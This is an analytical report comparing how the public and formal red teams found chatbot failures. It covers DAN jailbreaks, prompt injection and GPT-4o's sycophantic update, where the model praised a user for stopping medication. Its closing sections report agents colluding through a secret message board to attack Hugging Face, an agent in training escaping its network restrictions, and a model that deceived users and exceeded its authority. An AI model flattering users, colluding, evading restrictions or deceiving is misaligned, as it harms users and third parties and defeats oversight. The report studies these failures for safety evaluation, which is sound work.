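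GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are now several generations old, and these results don't show how the models of 2026 would respond. The original DAN prompts would probably do badly if reused word for word, since developers have had more than three years to train against them. That alone wouldn't show much, because after the November 2023 update the same jailbreaks became effective again with a few typing errors added. Researchers also still treat the underlying weakness as unsolved. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from Wei and colleagues' second cause and proposes that techniques a model resists one at a time may work in combination. A fair retest of the 2023 jailbreaks would need to include reworded and combined versions as well as the originals.

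## Comparison: what the public found and what formal testing found

The table below compares what developers found with what the public found. The second column covers what developers and the testers they engaged had found before the public could use the product, as far as published documents show. A finding about another company's model counts, because it shows that somebody in the industry knew about the problem. "The public" means everyone other than developers and those testers, including security firms and independent researchers.

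| Failure | Did developers record it before launch? | Did the public find it? | What the public added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play jailbreaks | Yes, though Anthropic's staff found them informally | Yes, within a day of ChatGPT's launch | Techniques, including reusable prompts such as DAN |
| Prompt injection | No published record | Yes, an outside firm and then Twitter users | A category, techniques and minor consequences |
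| Indirect prompt injection | No published record | Yes, security researchers | A category |
| Persona breakdown in long conversations | No published test, though Microsoft had complaints from a trial | Yes, trial users and then Bing's users | Probably a category |
| Invented facts | Yes, with measured rates | Yes | Consequences, such as false citations in court |
| Emotional attachment | No published test, though the effect was known from ELIZA | Yes, users of companion apps | Consequences |
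| Strange tokens | No published record | Yes, two researchers | A category |
| Expert-level chemical or cyber assistance | Yes, in GPT-4 | No well-documented case | Nothing established |
| Autonomous behaviour | ARC tested GPT-4 and found it ineffective | No test comparable to ARC's | Nothing established |

Specialists found three of the four categories that the public seems to have contributed. Preamble was an AI safety company, Greshake and colleagues were security researchers, and Rumbelow and Watkins were on a training programme for AI safety research. They needed access to the models, but they did not need millions of other people to be using them. Ordinary customers found the fourth category, the persona breakdown, and the first known complaints about it came from a little-publicised trial in India.

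The count also depends on how finely we divide the failures. It drops to three new categories if we treat indirect injection as another route for prompt injection, and drops further if we also class Bing's insults as offensive language, which Anthropic's workers had often tried to elicit. It makes more sense to keep the persona breakdown separate, because many of Bing's users, unlike Anthropic's workers, were not asking for offensive text.

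People posted their successes without counting their attempts, so no row lists a frequency among the public's findings. Researchers such as Shen and colleagues later measured the success rates of the public's prompts.

### The arithmetic of scale

The public had far more time than any hired team. According to Murgia, about 50 experts each spent 10 to 40 hours testing GPT-4, or 500 to 2,000 hours in total. If a million people each use a chatbot for five minutes, that adds up to about 83,000 hours, more than 40 times the experts' maximum. Ganguli and colleagues found that Anthropic's crowdworkers could each finish at least ten conversations an hour, so their 38,961 attacks took at most about 3,900 hours.

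Extra time matters most for rare failures. If a failure has probability p of occurring in any one conversation, the chance of getting through n conversations without it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the formula gives these results:

| Number of conversations | Chance of at least one failure |
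|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2% |
| 20,000 | 18% |
| 38,961 | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | more than 99.99% |

The experts would have held 2,000 conversations if they had all worked the full 40 hours and spent an hour on each. At ten an hour, they would have held 20,000 and probably still missed the failure. A million users would trigger it about ten times on average.

The public's advantage almost disappears for common failures. A failure that occurs once in 100 conversations has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in 500. Most of the failures in the comparison seem to have been this common, at least for somebody who tried the right thing. Users broke ChatGPT's safeguards within a day, scientists noticed Galactica's errors within hours, and Roose got his first alarming answer from Bing in one evening. A small team could have found all of these, so the number of users alone doesn't explain why the public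 got the credit.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The formula treats every conversation as an independent draw with the same chance of failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general version that gives each query its own probability:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This version can represent skill, because experts can raise p by choosing good questions. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 ordinary conversations but once in 500 conversations about chemical synthesis. A team that held 2,000 conversations about synthesis would have a 98% chance of seeing the failure, compared with 2% for a team that held 2,000 ordinary conversations.

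A bad choice can reduce p to zero. For example, a team that always stops after four messages will never see a failure that takes an hour to appear, no matter how many conversations it holds.

Users' attempts are not independent. Thousands of people pasted in the same DAN prompt, and OpenAI learned much less from the thousandth copy than from the first. If a million conversations contain only 10,000 different ideas, and every copy of an idea gets the same result, the effective sample size is 10,000. The chance of finding a failure that occurs once in 100,000 attempts then drops from near certainty to about 10%. In practice the loss is smaller, because a model's answers vary and a prompt that doesn't work once may work on the next attempt. People who improved a copied prompt also had a better chance of finding a failure than if they had started from scratch.

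The largest correction is for failures that users don't recognise or report. Suppose that each of the ten or so users in a million who trigger the rare failure has only a one in 1,000 chance of noticing it and telling someone who could act on it. The chance that the developer hears of it is then about 1%, which is lower than the experts' 2% if we assume that the experts recognise and report everything they see. The figure of one in 1,000 is invented, but it isn't absurd for a subtle error in a field that few users know. Nearly everyone would recognise an insult or a declaration of love as a problem, and many would post a screenshot. The public is therefore much better at finding obvious failures than subtle ones, even if both are equally rare.

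Heather Frase, one of GPT-4's testers, told Murgia that there should be a public ledger for incidents involving language models, like those for consumer fraud. With a ledger, people would report a larger share of failures, but they still wouldn't report the ones they don't recognise.

Developers can also estimate the risk of some rare failures without a million users. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, observed that a prompt that appears to fail may still have a small chance of working. They measured that chance for each prompt in a small test set, took the ten highest values and extrapolated the trend to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

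To use the method, a developer must know which failures to look for. The misuse tests covered instructions for 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, and another language model wrote the prompts. Jones and colleagues also assumed that the test prompts and later prompts came from the same distribution, which would not hold for real users. Their method can show that a known failure will become a problem at scale, but it can't reveal an unfamiliar category of failure such as Bing's declarations of love.

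### What only experts could judge

Hired experts had the clearest advantage in evaluating dangerous technical advice. GPT-4's testers found that its wrong answers about weapons often appeared persuasive, and that it repeated popular misconceptions about radioactivity. Most users could not have spotted such errors.

Software could not replace the experts. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reviews the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024. The team uses language models to grade answers and finds them good at simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, so it has repeatedly called in specialists.

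Experts could also test whether an answer would be useful outside the chat window. The tester who connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools tried to buy one of the compounds it had proposed. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the parcel arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not say whether the supplier knew that the tester worked at a university or had made a mistake. One order proves little about suppliers in general, but it tested a real obstacle to obtaining a compound, and screenshots of jailbreaks included no such test.

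The experts had an advantage partly because they could use a version of GPT-4 with few protections. A chemist using ChatGPT would first have needed a jailbreak, and would then have had trouble telling whether a poor answer came from gaps in the model's knowledge or from the jailbreak.

However, the public also included experts. Brian Hood knew that he had not been convicted of bribery, and Avianca's lawyers could check whether a court decision existed. A panel of 50 people cannot include an expert on every person, place and profession that a chatbot might be asked about. Hired experts were essential mainly where few people can judge the answer and where publishing it for others to check would be dangerous.

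### What only varied or prolonged use could reveal

Some failures, such as emotional attachment and excessive trust, are changes in the user, so a test of the model's answers cannot measure them. OpenAI pointed out that invented facts can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because people who have checked its answers on familiar subjects start to trust it on unfamiliar ones. It also suspected that the model's cautious phrasing might increase this trust, and that users might pay less attention to the warnings over time. Formal testers had identified the danger, but they could not observe habits that users had not yet formed.

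OpenAI advised companies that build on GPT-4 to consider how changes to its tone or "perceived personality" might affect users. It published this advice a month after a change to Replika distressed its users, though we can't tell whether OpenAI had Replika in mind.

Other problems arise only when many people use the same model at once. OpenAI gave the example of several banks that all consult GPT-4 about risks in the economy. If they get similar answers, they may make similar decisions and create a risk that none would have created alone. Neither an expert nor a customer would notice anything wrong in a single conversation.

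Testers can imitate some kinds of ordinary use. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe conversations in which Microsoft's red team played users who had lost someone close, wanted mental health advice or intended to harm themselves. The team was also working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for judging the replies. A counselling chatbot suggested suicide to one of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed. Such tests could have caught that response, but not the effects of weeks of use.

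The Microsoft team argues that harmful content is probably worse when it reaches a person who did nothing to provoke it than when somebody extracts the same content with a jailbreak. Yet the team believes most AI safety research assumes that the user is an attacker. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly criticizes red-teaming for focusing too narrowly on technical vulnerabilities in models. A team with that focus would have had little reason to ask what a lawyer would do with ChatGPT's citations, or what a Samsung engineer would do with faulty source code.

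Formal tests have since moved closer to ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes four phases of outside testing. In the first, 10 testers held single-turn conversations, and in the last, 65 testers held longer ones through the real phone app. Testing of this kind would have made a failure like Bing's easier to find, although it still lasted months rather than years and the testers knew they were testing.

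### How formal exercises differed from one another

The formal testing exercises had little in common. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six of them in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. Microsoft tested Bing, OpenAI tested GPT-4, DeepMind tested its model Gopher, and Anthropic tested two generations of Claude. The sixth was a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, where visitors attacked models from several companies.

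The teams were of three kinds, and each tended to look in different places:

| Team | Typical conditions | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen experts | Months of testing, sometimes with safeguards removed | Risks outside the experts' fields |
| Crowds | About 30 to 50 minutes per task | Risks that take time or skill to bring out |
| Language models | Large numbers of automatic prompts | Harms missing from the data used to train the automatic judge |

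Crowds under time pressure kept returning to areas where harmful answers were easy to get. Feffer and colleagues found no example of a crowd with open instructions and plenty of time, but they thought one might explore a wider range of risks if experts helped assess the results. ChatGPT's users were close to being such a crowd, but nobody had arranged for experts to help assess what they found.

The study may also help explain why Microsoft missed or tolerated Bing's behaviour. Feffer and colleagues note, citing one of their two sources on Bing, that some early work described as red-teaming was mainly open-ended experimentation to learn what a model could do. If Microsoft's testers spent much of their effort this way, they may have spent less time trying to provoke bad behaviour, but the evidence is too slight to be sure.

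Each of the six exercises found harmful behaviour, including problems that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. None led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues often could not tell whether developers had adequately fixed what the testers found. Outsiders also had trouble getting a response. In one case Feffer and colleagues cite, researchers made ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data and told OpenAI 90 days before publishing. OpenAI changed ChatGPT only after the paper came out.

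Feffer and colleagues worked from public reports and news stories, so they may have underestimated what companies did in private. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe one company's practice more fully, but they write as insiders and do not list what their team missed. The team tested for problems ranging from conventional software flaws to persuasion and gender bias. Some of this testing was more methodical than the public's usually was. To check an image generator for gender bias, for example, the team submitted each prompt 50 times and counted the men and women in the pictures, since a single picture could not have established a bias.

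Microsoft's team also found that simple, handwritten attacks like those hobbyists used often worked as well as mathematical ones that require full access to a model, and sometimes better. In several operations, the team used indirect prompt injection to change a product's behaviour and extract private data. Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated this attack from outside, and by then formal testers used it routinely.

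### Why the comparison is uneven

Unpublished tests are the most serious problem. Only three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied led to the publication of specific harmful outputs, and only Anthropic's earlier one produced a full public dataset. Companies withheld other results as too sensitive. "No published record" in the comparison table may therefore mean that a developer found the problem but didn't publish it. This makes the public's findings look more original than they were, especially for ChatGPT and Bing, whose testing records are the thinnest. Feffer and colleagues recommend that developers at least name the major risks they knowingly left untested.

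The two groups also tested different models. OpenAI's experts worked on GPT-4 while the public was using ChatGPT with the weaker GPT-3.5, and Anthropic's workers had attacked models that the public never saw. Even the GPT-4 experts mostly used versions that differed from the released one. OpenAI tested the released version internally on 10 March 2023, four days before the launch, and had tested several similar versions earlier. No row of the table compares both groups on the same model over the same period. The difference in models matters most for chemistry and autonomy. If ChatGPT's users found no dangerous chemical assistance, GPT-3.5 may not have been capable of providing much.

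Publicity affected which failures are in the table. A chatbot that declares its love makes a better story than one that invents more facts in Farsi than in English, although the second problem, which Roya Pakzad found in GPT-4, may affect more people. Failures that neither group noticed are missing, so the table can't be used to estimate what share of all failures either group found.

Formal testers also learned from public use. OpenAI used customers' prompts in GPT-4's refusal training and investigated unusual traffic for new kinds of abuse. Microsoft's testing software can now rewrite a prompt in various encodings, a trick that users tried on ChatGPT in its first week. If a red team in 2024 catches a role-play jailbreak or a request in base64, that is good evidence about testing in 2024, but much weaker evidence about whether a red team would have thought of the same attack in the autumn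 of 2022, before hobbyists had spent two years demonstrating it.

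## Arguments for and against using public release as a test

Before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI planned to learn from public use of its systems. Under a policy it calls iterative deployment, the company releases a system, watches how people use it, and applies the lessons to that system and the next one. The case for this policy depends on three claims: real use is too varied to reproduce in a laboratory, early models do only limited harm, and developers fix problems soon after they appear. Each claim has some support from 2022 and 2023 but also faces an objection.

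### What a laboratory can't supply

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) argues that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. The company's best evidence is in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which covers nearly two years of selling access to GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation. It capped the length of GPT-3's outputs because people running earlier propaganda campaigns had written long texts by hand. A pilot study then showed that the cap had little effect on how often customers broke the rules. Meanwhile, OpenAI caught people using GPT-3 for purposes it had not expected or had thought would be rare, including spam for dubious medical products and racist role play.

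Much of what went wrong after ChatGPT's launch was less surprising, which counts against Kevin Scott's claim that a laboratory could never have discovered Bing's behaviour. Microsoft's remark that building such a product "can't be done solely in the lab" is easier to accept, but it only justifies following laboratory tests with real use, not skipping tests that the company could have run first. OpenAI also learned its lessons from GPT-3 from customers it had admitted gradually, so those lessons don't show that a company needs to admit everyone at once.

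### How much harm an early model can do

The claim about limited harm depends on a view of AI progress that OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* sets out. If artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most kinds of intellectual work, arrived in a sudden jump, developers could learn little about it from today's models. They could only practise for it by treating those models with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI gives its decision to withhold GPT-2, its 2019 model, as an example. If progress instead comes in small steps, each model resembles the next, so developers can learn about the next model from failures that do fairly little harm. OpenAI now holds this second view and concludes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

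Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety* reports that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. GPT-2 does seem a poor example of the opposite of learning in small steps, because OpenAI withheld the model at first and released it later, which looks much like that approach.

The more serious objection is that harm can be small on average and still be terrible for a few people. Most of DAN's output hurt nobody, but if the Chai chatbot contributed to the Belgian man's death, no later fix could undo it. A small improvement in capability can also lead to a large increase in use. ChatGPT's model was only modestly better than those OpenAI already sold to programmers, yet the free chat page brought in millions of people who had never used such a model.

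OpenAI can reply that holding back weak chatbots would leave the public unprepared for much stronger ones. It argues that society "must have time to update and adjust". This argument has some merit, since lawyers learned from the Mata case that they have good reason to check a chatbot's citations. But people could have got used to chatbots just as well without the faults that developers were able to find before release.

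### Whether fixes keep up with attackers

A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change it for every user at once. Microsoft limited the length of Bing's conversations the day after Roose's column appeared. A developer that lets people download a model can't do this, because nobody can recall the copies.

Fast repairs help less when the public report of a flaw also shows people how to exploit it. Anyone could copy a jailbreak from Reddit, and some jailbreaks kept working for months. The usual reply is that attackers would have found the flaws anyway, and that secrecy leaves everyone else defenceless. This reply applies well to prompt injection, because Goodside's public examples warned businesses that had no way of knowing about Preamble's private report. It applies less well to jailbreaks, because only the developer could retrain the model, so a private report would have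 been enough if the developer had acted on it.

Users had little reason to expect that, as Kumar's emails to OpenAI and Gupta's complaint to Microsoft had shown. OpenAI had a feedback form, but neither company had a reliable way to get a stranger's warning to someone who could fix the problem. Warnings reached those people through publicity instead, which favoured funny or shocking failures.

### Users who had not volunteered

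The hobbyists who attacked chatbots chose to do so, as did visitors to the DEF CON event in August 2023, an organised successor to their efforts. The person who asked Bing for a film time had not chosen to test it, although both companies had called their releases previews, which gave users some notice that the products were unfinished. Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley had no notice, and no on-screen warning could have obtained their consent, because they were harmed by ChatGPT's answers to other people.

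Most new products have faults that their first customers discover, and chatbot users got a useful service in return, often for free. This defence is reasonable for adults who can read the warning and stop using the product, but much weaker for bystanders and people in a crisis. OpenAI has written that everyone affected by AI should have "a significant say" in its development, and that releasing its products brought more people into the discussion. But those people could only comment on a decision the company had already made.

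Competition makes the argument harder to trust, because a company that wants to beat its rivals to market can say it is releasing early to learn. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expressed concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and in 2023 it asked for global governance so that "no one cuts corners to get ahead". Outsiders can't see a company's motives, but they could judge its plans if it announced before a launch what it hoped to learn and which results would make it withdraw the product. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft is known to have done this for ChatGPT or Bing.

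### Staged access

OpenAI had released GPT-3 and InstructGPT gradually, but it skipped this approach with ChatGPT. It first offered the earlier models as private betas, reviewed what customers planned to build, and limited how much text they could generate. It tried riskier uses, such as writing long texts, with a few customers first. It ended the waiting list only when it felt more confident that it could detect misuse.

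Staged access addresses several objections to public release. The first users can agree to be testers, mistakes reach fewer people, and the developer has time to read the reports. But a smaller group is less likely than the public to find rare failures, and staged access helps only if the company acts on what it learns. Microsoft's small, early trial in India produced a written warning months before Bing's launch.

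### The flattering update of April 2025

Two years after Bing's launch, OpenAI had far more experience of testing but still missed a problem that its users spotted within days. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it also fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user said he was going to stop taking his medication, it replied, "I am so proud of you", according to a Reddit post quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025).

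Complaints came almost immediately. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025) reports that on 25 April Altman agreed with a user who had found the model "very yes-man like lately". The word "lately" suggests that the user was partly complaining about earlier versions, so this example may overstate how fast users noticed the problem in this one. By Sunday OpenAI had also decided that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

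OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave the details. OpenAI trained its models on several reward signals, and for this update it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believed that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

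The tests before launch had mostly gone well, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. The small share of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company relied on the favourable results and launched it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* gives a less flattering account. It says the team responsible for the model's tone found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but managers approved it because users came back to it more often. OpenAI says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The two accounts conflict on how clear the warning was, but agree that people inside the company sensed a problem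 before the public did.

Supporters of iterative deployment can point out that users exposed the fault within days and that OpenAI removed it quickly. But OpenAI had already tried the update on members of the public. That trial was misleading because it measured whether people liked the answers, and the fault was that the answers were too likeable. Users' written complaints gave the company information that the ratings lacked. OpenAI didn't say how many people used the faulty version, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

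Some users may have been least able to recognise the problem when it affected them most. According to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March, a month before the update, from people describing incredible conversations with a chatbot that understood them as no person ever had. The writers thought they were reporting something wonderful and did not recognise it as a warning sign.

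OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had no reason to look for a difference. It promised to announce even small updates, to treat personality problems as a possible reason to block a launch, and in some cases to let volunteers try a new version first, which is a form of staged access with consent.

### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a way to learn from ordinary use before releasing a model. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it to use their data, removes identifying details, and replaces the old model's last reply with one from the new model. Another model checks the new replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI searches separately for new kinds. The share of bad replies is a forecast of how often the new model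 will misbehave after release, which OpenAI can later compare with what happened.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports OpenAI's test of replay on about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might come out as 15. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Where the rate of a type of forbidden content changed substantially between models, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases out of 13, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But overall, replay was no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor.

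Replay also makes tests harder for models to detect. Newer models can often distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently when they do, a problem developers hardly faced in 2022. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of replayed conversations, which is close to the rate for real ones.

Replaying old conversations with a new model would probably have caught the flattery of April 2025 if somebody had thought to check for it, since flattery shows in single replies. Bing's behaviour would have been harder to catch because, by the end of Roose's conversation, Bing was continuing two hours of its own increasingly strange text. In a replay, the old model wrote the earlier replies. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments, but the models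 they studied may not have had Bing's fault.

Replay can also miss rare failures. OpenAI says it can't measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Replay also needs an earlier release to supply the conversations. OpenAI could not have tested the first ChatGPT by replaying ChatGPT conversations, and older conversations may be of little use for testing a product that lets people do something new.

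### When the test itself does harm

Replaying an agent, a model that runs commands and changes files on its own, is riskier than replaying a chatbot. Williams and colleagues note that with real tools, "the very harms we are trying to forecast" could happen during the test, so they had another model imitate the tools' responses.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a much narrower kind of iterative deployment for models built for long tasks. It explains that employees had been using one such model under monitoring when it failed in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew the model, turned the failures into new tests, added safeguards, and then restored limited access. The company still learned from real use, but its own staff were the first users.

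Even keeping a model inside the company may not protect outsiders. That same month, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a hard cybersecurity test. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found one another through a secret message board and that roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the attack as a coordinated hack that lasted several days. Like Hood in the case of ChatGPT, Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test.

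Quick fixes offer less protection against agents. On 20 September, an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. That was far faster than the rollback of GPT-4o, but still a long time to leave software running that can attack other computers.

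Eight days later, OpenAI said it had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and that it sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority or on telling users what it had done. Public release can't be the first check on faults like these, because a user can stop using a rude chatbot but may not learn what an agent has done until it has harmed someone else.
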